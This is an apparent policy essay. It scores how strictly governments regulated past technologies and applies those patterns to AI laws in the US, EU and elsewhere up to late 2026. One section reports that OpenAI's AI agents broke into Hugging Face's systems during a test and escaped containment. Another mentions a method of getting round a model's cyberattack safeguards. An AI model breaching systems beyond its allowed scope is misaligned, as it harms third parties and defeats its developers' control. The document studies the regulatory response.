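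Section 230 still has considerable force. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied it to dismiss a suit by Rohingya plaintiffs, who said that posts on Facebook had incited violence against them in Myanmar. The harm was far worse than in the Los Angeles case, but it came from what users wrote. The Supreme Court could also restore some of the lost protection. In August, Meta asked it to review a Nevada ruling that allowed a similar design claim.

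### How long a settlement lasts

The central sentence of Section 230 has not changed since 1996. A 1997 prediction that American platforms would owe nothing for harm to their users would have held for about twenty years, but in 2026 it is wrong, at least for now. Over that time the industry became rich, its harms became visible, and its internal documents gave juries a reason to blame the company as well as the person who posted.

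Court decisions that rest on the state of technology can also lose force when the technology changes. Reno v. ACLU depended partly on how hard it was to check ages online in 1997. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

Past settlements have lasted for such different periods that they give no standard lifespan to apply to AI. The nuclear monopoly lasted eight years, Section 230 went 22 years before Congress first narrowed it, and the cap on nuclear liability has lasted almost seventy. The cap may have survived because no accident has yet produced claims above it, so it has left no victim unpaid, whereas courts applying Section 230 turned away victims every year.

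The law does not always become stricter as an industry grows. The Supreme Court narrowed copyright liability in Cox on the same day as the Los Angeles verdict. A useful forecast therefore needs a year as well as a score. Congress could plausibly limit AI companies' liability by 2030, and courts could work around most of that limit by 2050.

### The scores

The 2026 liability score depends on the type of claim. Platforms still owe almost nothing for a user's libel but may owe ordinary damages for a harmful design. If a single score has to cover both, 1 is the fairest, though it doesn't describe any existing rule. The control score of 2 for services to minors reflects Meta's deal with the states, which binds only Meta. Most other platforms would score 0 or 1.

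| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US online platforms, 1996 | 0: none, after courts blocked the indecency rules | 0: immunity for users' posts |
| US online platforms, users' posts, 2026 | 0: none for most sites | 0: immunity, with an exception for sex trafficking |
| US online platforms, design for minors, 2026 | 2: court-approved limits on Meta | 2: negligence and product liability, under appeal |

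## Which factors separated permissive from restrictive outcomes

In these histories, lawmakers imposed binding control in advance (a control score of 2 or more) when the technology had done visible harm that people blamed on it. They also did so when few people yet used the technology lawfully, so a strict rule burdened hardly anyone. Technologies with many lawful users and no such harm scored 0 or 1. Liability instead depended mostly on whether the harm came from the product itself or from a customer's deliberate wrong.

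### Fifteen decisions and seven factors

The table below covers two decisions for each technology, plus a third for recombinant DNA because the United States and Europe chose different rules for crops. It marks each of seven factors yes or no at the time of the decision.

- Input: every user needed a physical object or material that officials could find and inspect.
- Harm: people had seen the technology do serious harm, and blamed it or the company behind it more than its users.
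- Users: many people or firms already used it lawfully.
- National rule: the industry was asking for one.
- Speech: a court had treated the technology, or what it carried, as protected speech.
- Foreign: suppliers abroad could reach customers without passing through customs.
- Experts: most experts agreed that the technology needed special precautions.

| Decision | Control | Liability | Input | Harm | Users | National rule | Speech | Foreign | Experts |
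|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats, 1838 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| US steamboats, 1852 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| US cars, 1916 | 1 | 2 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| US cars, 1966 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| US nuclear energy, 1946 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| US nuclear energy, 1957 | 3 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
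| US DNA research on grants, 1976 | 2 | 2 | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| US modified crops, 1986 | 2 | 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| European modified crops, 1990 | 3 | 2 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| US video recorders, 1984 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| US digital audio recorders, 1992 | 2 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| US encryption exports, 1993 | 3 | 1 | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
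| US encryption exports, 2000 | 1 | 1 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| US online platforms, 1996 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| US platforms, design for minors, 2026 | 2 | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Several of these codes are arguable. The 1957 nuclear law is coded "no" for harm because it concerned power reactors, which had not yet hurt the public, although the bomb had. Encryption in 1993 is coded "no" for users because, although banks already used it, ordinary customers did not yet need it for online shopping. Video recorders are coded "no" for foreign supply because, although Japanese companies made most of them, customs officers could have stopped shipments.

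### Consistency and coverage

Qualitative comparative analysis is a method for finding patterns in sets of cases that are often too small for ordinary statistics. Charles Ragin's *Set Relations in Social Research* defines its two basic measures. Both start from the number of cases that have the factor and the outcome.

- Consistency divides that number by all the cases with the factor. It shows how reliably the outcome accompanies the factor.
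- Coverage divides the same number by all the cases with the outcome. It shows how much of the outcome the factor could account for.

For example, ten of the fifteen decisions concerned a technology with a physical input that officials could inspect. Eight of those ten imposed binding control, a consistency of 0.80. Those eight were among eleven decisions that imposed binding control, a coverage of 0.73.

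| Factor | Outcome | With factor | With both | With outcome | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input | Control 2 or more | 10 | 8 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Visible, blamed harm | Control 2 or more | 5 | 5 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Expert agreement | Control 2 or more | 6 | 6 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Few lawful users | Control 2 or more | 7 | 7 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Many lawful users | Control 0 or 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
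| Protection as speech | Control 0 or 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Foreign supply | Control 0 or 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Industry wants a national rule | Liability 0 or 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Ragin thinks a pattern is hard to defend if its consistency is below 0.75. More recently, Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, gave 0.80 as an example of a possible threshold. Neither number is much help here, because 73 per cent of the decisions ended in binding control, so a factor unrelated to control would score about 0.73 anyway. A physical input scores 0.80, which is barely better. The two cases that don't fit are the cars of 1916 and the video recorder. Officials could easily have inspected both but saw no reason to.

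Having many lawful users shows the opposite profile. Its consistency is only 0.50, because Congress also regulated steamboats and cars that millions of people relied on. Its coverage is 1.00, because all four permissive decisions concerned a technology with many lawful users. When researchers test whether a factor is necessary, they read this coverage score as the consistency. *Increasing medication assisted treatment in rural primary care practice*, a medical study that uses the method, gives 0.9 as the usual standard for necessity and 0.8 for sufficiency. In this table, a large lawful user base therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for light control.

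Expert agreement also distinguishes restrictive from permissive outcomes well, but four of its six cases also involved visible harm. In the other two, the strict rules applied only to a few reactor builders and to scientists on government grants. Industry can also delay expert agreement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while lawmakers were deciding what to do.

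All eleven decisions to impose binding control involved either visible harm blamed on the technology or few lawful users, and none of the four permissive decisions involved either. This is one of 84 "this or that" rules that can be built from the seven factors and their opposites. If coin tosses had set every factor for every decision, the chance that at least one of those rules fitted all fifteen decisions would be at most about 1.4 per cent.

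Hindsight is a bigger worry than chance. Anyone coding these cases already knows how they ended, which can bias borderline codes towards the answer that fits. If banks were enough to make the 1993 code for users a "yes", encryption exports would become an exception. The table also leaves out occasions when lawmakers did nothing, such as when Congress passed no law after the fatal explosions on the Aetna and the Helen McGregor. If those two count as decisions, the consistency of visible harm falls from 1.00 to 5/7, or 0.71, and that of the combined rule to 11/13, or 0.85. Harm seems to make a strict rule likely eventually, sometimes after several disasters.

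The factors predict liability less well. The 1916 car decision and the 1984 video recorder decision have identical codes on all seven, yet Buick had to pay for its careless inspection and Sony owed the studios nothing. The obvious difference is that Buick's wheel collapsed under a careful driver, whereas Sony's recorder worked perfectly and its owner did the copying. An eighth factor, whether the harm came from the product itself, would be coded "yes" for ten decisions. Eight of those ten have a liability score of 2 or more, and none of the other five decisions does. The two "yes" decisions that score lower are both nuclear, and in them the government was protecting itself in 1946 and private firms in 1957.

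The two decisions on genetically modified crops are also coded identically on all seven factors, so none of the factors explains why Europe required approval for each product and the United States only for some.

### How other researchers have coded the cases

Vermeer's RAND study includes a small table showing whether four technologies had certain features. The last column below adds the control score of each technology's first main settlement.

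| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | First control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Internet | no | yes | decreasing | yes | 0 |
| Encryption products | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Genetic engineering | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |

Of the four features, only risk matches the scores exactly. All three risky technologies got binding control and the one without serious early risks got none, so consistency and coverage are both 1.00. Ragin warns against trusting such a result, since a pattern that holds in three cases out of three may well be luck and 17 out of 20 would be more convincing. Risk is also a poor guide to what happened later. The government gave up most of its encryption controls in 2000, when encryption was still dual-use and still worried the NSA.

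Vermeer's coding of physical assets is broader than the coding in the table of fifteen decisions. Vermeer codes the internet as "yes" because governments found some control through the equipment that carries it, and genetic engineering as "yes" because researchers work with cell cultures and human subjects. Adopting those two codes would raise the coverage of a physical input from 0.73 to 0.91 and lower its consistency from 0.80 to 0.77. The broader coding makes sense for Vermeer's question, which was what model of governance would suit each kind of AI, but it makes little difference for predicting strictness.

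*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects technologies that people held back despite strong incentives. It lists three that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Because all three outcomes were restrictive, any factor the cases share automatically has a consistency of 1.00, which makes the score meaningless. Coverage can still be calculated, and visible harm covers two of the three cases. Well-known disasters figured in the opposition to nuclear power and to the vaccine trials, but nobody has yet deployed geoengineering on a scale that could cause one.

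Geoengineering is the most useful addition because research on it was held back without an accident or a licensing law. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, spending $1–10 billion a year on geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented the research. A forecast based only on statutes would miss this kind of restraint, which resembles the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear who could have captured those benefits, so the incentive to pursue geoengineering may have been weaker than the figures suggest.

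The same essay gives a reason why licensing can become stricter than its designers intended. Regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. European ministers voting on genetically modified crops were in that position after 1996.

Visible harm abroad can lead to a strict law at home, but how a country reacts depends a lot on its politics. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes this effect in nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 after the accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided on its final phase-out after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The study cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year in extra operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional premature deaths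 a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and accidents saved about $0.2 billion. France kept getting about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Japan stopped all plans for new ones, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

### Six predictions

Each of these predictions has exceptions in the cases that suggested it.

1. Binding control in advance follows visible harm, provided people blame the technology or the company behind it. The failed steamboat bills are exceptions, and so is the maize scare of 2000, after which Congress left the law on modified food alone. Six of the eleven strict decisions also came without any such harm, all of them when the technology had few users. A new technology can therefore get a strict rule before anyone is hurt, but once it has spread, a strict rule usually needs victims.

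2. Controls attach to physical inputs, not information. The United States still licenses fissile material but has largely stopped licensing encryption software. The exceptions are the "born secret" rule of 1946, the encryption controls themselves and the order that silenced The Progressive in 1979. Governments clearly do try to control information, so the prediction is mainly about which controls last and work. International agreements give it some support. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five of them. Inspectors can visit nuclear and chemical plants, but the treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union broke that treaty in secret until defectors exposed it.

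3. An industry seeks a national rule, often with limits on liability, once states diverge. Universities did this in 1977 when towns began writing their own rules on recombinant DNA, and Congress passed nothing. Reactor builders wanted a cap in 1957 because they feared ruin, and differences between states had little to do with it. Car makers in 1966 got national standards mainly over their own resistance. The prediction concerns what companies will ask for. In the fifteen decisions, an industry that wanted a national rule ended up with a liability score of 0 or 1 four times out of six, and one of the four was the encryption rule of 2000, which did not change liability at all.

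4. Many lawful users and foreign supply loosen controls. Encryption had both by 2000, and video recorders were in millions of homes before Congress could agree on a levy. But Congress tightened the rules on steamboats in 1852 and cars in 1966, when each had more users than ever, because visible harm outweighed them. In Britain the order was reversed. Parliament relaxed the red flag law in 1896, when hardly anyone owned a car.

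5. Courts excuse makers for users' independent wrongs but not for their own design or encouragement. Sony and Cox won, while Grokster, Buick and Snap did not. The main exceptions on design are Evans v. General Motors, which excused a dangerous design in 1966, and the Backpage ruling of 2016. The first half of the prediction is also less secure than it looks, since Sony won by only one vote.

6. Courts seldom ban a technology and leave that to legislatures. The New Mexico judge who ruled against Meta would not touch endless scrolling. The exceptions tend to be narrow or short-lived, such as the order that delayed the frost bacteria experiment. The harshest was an injunction against Napster, which shut down its file-sharing service in 2001 because it could not comply, though other companies soon offered the same thing.

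### A test on firearms

The liability shield that Congress passed for firearms in 2005, and what followed, can test these predictions, which were based on other cases. The test is fair in that guns are a mass-market product with both lawful and criminal uses, though it is not blind, because the outcome is well known.

In the 1990s cities began suing gun manufacturers. According to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2022), they argued that the guns were defective, that the companies marketed and distributed them improperly, and that the spread of guns in some urban areas was a public nuisance. The companies risked having juries across the country set different rules. Giffords, a gun-control group, says the industry then successfully lobbied for protection. The NRA (2026), the main gun-rights organisation, calls the suits a tactic to disarm the public. Despite their opposing views,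 the two agree that the lawsuits came before the national legal protection, which fits the third prediction.

The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars suits in federal and state courts over someone else's criminal misuse of a gun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), it protects manufacturers, distributors, importers and dealers. Exceptions include suits against a seller who supplied a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. The law scores 1 for liability.

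Ordinary guns in the United States score 1 for control if background checks on buyers are excluded, as drivers' licences were for cars, and 2 if they are included. Dealers need licences and must run the checks, but no federal agency sets general safety standards for gun design.

The rule from the fifteen decisions predicts 0 or 1 for guns only if harm is coded "no". Guns killed about 30,000 Americans in 2005, more than half of them by suicide. The harm was visible, so the coding depends on whom people blamed. Congress blamed the person who fired, and wrote in the statute that lawsuits were punishing an industry for harm "solely caused by others". Gun-control groups blamed the industry as well. A forecaster in 2004 who agreed with them would have coded "yes" and predicted strict control. The prediction about liability is safer, because the suits were about what customers deliberately did.

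Gun laws give the first prediction mixed support. Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968 after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. But after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in 2012, a bill to extend background checks got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Britain banned almost all handguns within two years of a similar massacre at Dunblane in 1996. About 57,000 people had to give theirs up, whereas the United States has tens of millions of gun owners. So the size of the lawful user base, from the fourth prediction, explains these outcomes better than harm alone.

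Foreign supply is a poor predictor of permissive outcomes. In 1968 Congress restricted imports of cheap handguns but did not loosen the rules for American companies, which went on making similar ones. Smuggling from the United States has undermined Mexico's very strict gun laws but has not led Mexico to relax them. Foreign supply probably loosens the law only when domestic companies are losing sales to it, as American software companies said they were in the 1990s.

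Physical control fits gun regulation well. Federal law treats one part, the frame or receiver, as the gun, and manufacturers must put a serial number on it. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that extends this to some kits of unfinished parts. The exception is an export rule that restricts posting files for 3D-printing a frame, even though such files are very hard to keep off the internet.

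The fifth prediction got its clearest test in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously on 5 June 2025. Mexico accused seven American manufacturers of aiding and abetting dealers who sold guns to traffickers for drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, much of which is reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), accepted that such sales happen and the manufacturers know it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not named any dealer. The Court held that the companies were not accomplices merely because they knew some buyers would break the law and failed to stop them.

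Kagan contrasted this with Direct Sales v. United States (1943), about a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy offered him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were among its customers. The law treats that conduct as encouragement, so the pharmacy was guilty.

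Mexico also complained about the companies' own choices, including military-style rifles, Spanish-language names and serial numbers that criminals could remove. Kagan answered that the rifles are legal and popular, that the names may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans, and that federal law does not require better serial numbers. Design counted for less here than it did against Snap, partly because of the 2005 statute. The statute allows suits over defective designs, but if someone fired the gun while committing a crime, the crime counts as the only cause of the injury.

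Claims that a manufacturer encouraged misuse have fared better than claims about a product's design. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook sued Remington under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law over how it advertised the rifle. The state's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the families later settled for $73 million. The fifth prediction is right about users' wrongdoing and about encouragement, but wrong about design where Congress has stepped in. The Mexico ruling is also weaker support than it seems, because Kagan relied on Twitter v. Taamneh and the same reasoning produced Cox, so the three rulings are not independent evidence.

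The shield did not end the disagreement between states. New York and California have passed laws that try to use the exception for companies that break marketing rules. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA)* describes protections that Arizona and Iowa have added. By March 2026, the industry's trade association and several manufacturers had asked the Supreme Court to hear their challenge to New York's law. A June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026) would amend the 2005 statute to "clarify" how broad the immunity is. Companies went back to Washington as soon as states found a way around the first national rule, so the third prediction may describe a cycle.

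The sixth prediction holds up best. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, which faulted Mexico for attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". Three years after Congress shielded gun makers from many lawsuits, the Supreme Court struck down a handgun ban in District of Columbia v. Heller that Washington's city council had passed in 1976.

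## What legislatures and governments have done about AI

By early December 2026 three American states had passed safety laws for frontier AI, and Congress had passed none. The European Union had a stricter law than any of the three states but had postponed part of it. The first four predictions drawn from the older technologies concern legislatures and governments, so they can be checked against this record.

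By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and nobody could point to a serious accident caused by a frontier model. In the fifteen earlier decisions, technologies with many lawful users and no visible harm scored 0 or 1 for control in advance. From this pattern, a forecaster would have expected at most a duty to disclose or register.

Federal policy matched that forecast at first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

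### State laws that shrank

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

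Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53. It kept the 10^26 threshold and the written plan, which large developers must now publish, but left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act is a similar law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislative leaders agreed to bring its text close to California's. From January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

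Illinois went a little further in July 2026, adding audits by outside firms to the duty to manage and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York clearly score 1. Illinois could score 2 because of the audits, which would make it a small exception to the forecast.

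The first prediction was that binding control follows visible harm that people blame on the technology or its maker. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, allow a fairly direct test. Parents in Florida and California had blamed chatbots for their teenage sons' suicides. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to regularly remind minors that they are talking to software, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. This law scores 2, so California set the stricter rule for the technology with identifiable victims. But Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering many such chatbots to minors, so even with sympathetic victims, supporters did not get everything they wanted.

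Colorado moved the other way, replacing its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act was the first comprehensive state law on AI and covered companies that used AI to help decide matters such as hiring, housing and insurance. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) says these companies had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, tell consumers about it and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Industry and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, objected to the law, and its supporters had no scandal with a victim to cite in its defence. The state postponed the start date, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. On 14 May the state passed the replacement, which starts in January 2027. It still covers automated decisions of this kind but drops the risk-management programmes.

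### Asking Washington to overrule the states

The third prediction was that an industry seeks a national rule, often with limits on liability, once state laws diverge. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal rule in their place. Many technology companies and investors supported this provision, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

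Lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills by March 2026, according to Mills. President Trump had tried to deter the states without Congress through an executive order in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold federal money from those states. It exempted child safety laws. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the threat depends largely on the courts.

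Since then the proposals in Congress have taken less from the states or asked more of the companies.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What developers would owe |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing new |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Published safety frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Published frameworks, audits and obedience to emergency orders |
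| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope not published | A duty of care, and no release if the government blocks it |

The June draft, which its sponsors called the Great American AI Act, satisfied few people. Roll Call quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objecting that it turned the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The draft's main duties also applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that had no products to sell could have avoided them.

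Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pass a yearly audit. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also give a government-licensed outside organisation continuous access to its safety records.

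The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 on a final one. The company could challenge the order in court. Ignoring it would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million for one violation lasting a full 45-day order. Nobody would need permission before releasing a model, so the bill scores 2.

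The July bill's narrower preemption won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that archives congressional press statements. Under the bill, states would keep their laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors. They would also keep their generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence. The 1966 car safety law similarly preempted some state laws and preserved others.

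By September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models. The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The bill would score 3 if officials had to review every powerful model, but 2 if they could only step in when a model looked dangerous.

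The third prediction is right about what companies asked for, but so far wrong about liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models, but the bill did not advance. By September 2026 senators were discussing adding liability instead. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, summed up his view at a hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure someone or damage critical infrastructure. Congress capped reactor builders' liability in 1957 because it feared they would otherwise not build, and it has had no reason to fear that about AI companies.

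### The Hugging Face breach as a focusing event

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The breach injured nobody, but blame was unusually easy to assign because OpenAI was running the test itself. In most disputes over a dual-use technology, the maker can point to a customer who misused it.

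The FRONTIER Act was already under way before the breach. Its sponsors had published the June draft about seven weeks earlier, and the bill's text is dated 22 July, the day before they introduced it. At the launch, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, argued for the bill by citing a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan. The same day, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was following the matter. The Illinois legislature had also passed its bill before the breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the June draft, describes the Illinois bill as already passed.

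Congress reacted to the breach mostly in September, after its summer recess. On 10 September Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information for assessing its models. That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also connected this activity to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused the companies of putting competition ahead of safety, so the breach was probably not the only cause.

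On 16 September ten House members asked their leaders to act urgently on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", in a letter published with Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Three of the ten already sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that the incident helped people who already wanted a law make their case more than it changed minds. Two days later Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed letting the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. This was a move towards stricter control, since Trump's executive order of 2 June had made such reviews voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

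The clearest change of mind was in California, where Governor Newsom ordered officials on 18 September to explore a "kill switch" for AI, according to Mills. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

None of this had become federal law by early December, about 135 days after the Hugging Face disclosure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still revising it in November. Congress passed the first steamboat law 73 days after the Moselle exploded, but the Senate had already passed a steamboat bill before the explosion. The car safety law took ten months from the publication of Nader's book. Four and a half months is too short to call the prediction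 wrong.

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress. Democrats won the November elections, so control of Congress will change, though President Trump can still veto what it passes. A bill with sponsors from both parties should have a better chance than most after the change. Democrats may demand more in exchange for preemption, which would continue the trend in the table above.

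The breach therefore counts as a focusing event only in the sense that it put AI agents on the agenda. It is not yet clear whether it will lead to binding federal control, since Congress passed no law after the Aetna and Helen McGregor disasters.

### Chips, models and the order of June 2026

The second prediction was that controls attach to physical inputs and controls on information tend not to last. American AI export policy is a good test because the government tried both kinds of control.

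Since October 2022 exporters have needed a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls have varied, and in 2025 President Trump allowed some sales in return for a share of the revenue. But the basic system survived a change of president without officials from three governments having to agree on it.

 The Biden administration wrote the rules, and the second Trump administration has kept them and in places tightened them.

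A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, because nothing crossed the Chinese border. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The government wants to control a service, computation, and does so by controlling the hardware that computation requires.

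The attempt to control models directly was shorter-lived. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The withdrawal supports the prediction less than it seems to, because the same rule limited chip sales to most of the world and the complaints were mainly about chips.

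On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

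The government was worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government published no detailed case to check the claim against. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that officials let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June. Four days later the department lifted the remaining restrictions, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

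The order lasted 18 days, which fits the prediction. While in force, it worked in a way that the encryption controls of the 1990s never did. Officials could not recall Zimmermann's program once it was on the internet, but Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so one letter to the company was enough. For legal purposes, a frontier model that stays on its maker's servers resembles a reactor more than a piece of software, because access to it can be cut off at a single point. This is not true of a model with public weights.

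The second prediction is right so far, with that qualification. The FRONTIER Act would also allow federal agencies to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency orders. That would probably prevent another sudden letter, but the act would give the government lasting power over models themselves, which would make the prediction look less accurate.

### Europe and China

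Contrary to the forecast, the EU's AI Act became law in 2024, when AI already had many users in Europe and had caused no disaster. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared.

Those duties have applied since August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It can also order a model off the market, but providers don't need its approval to release one.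 These rules score 2, so the first prediction is wrong for Europe.

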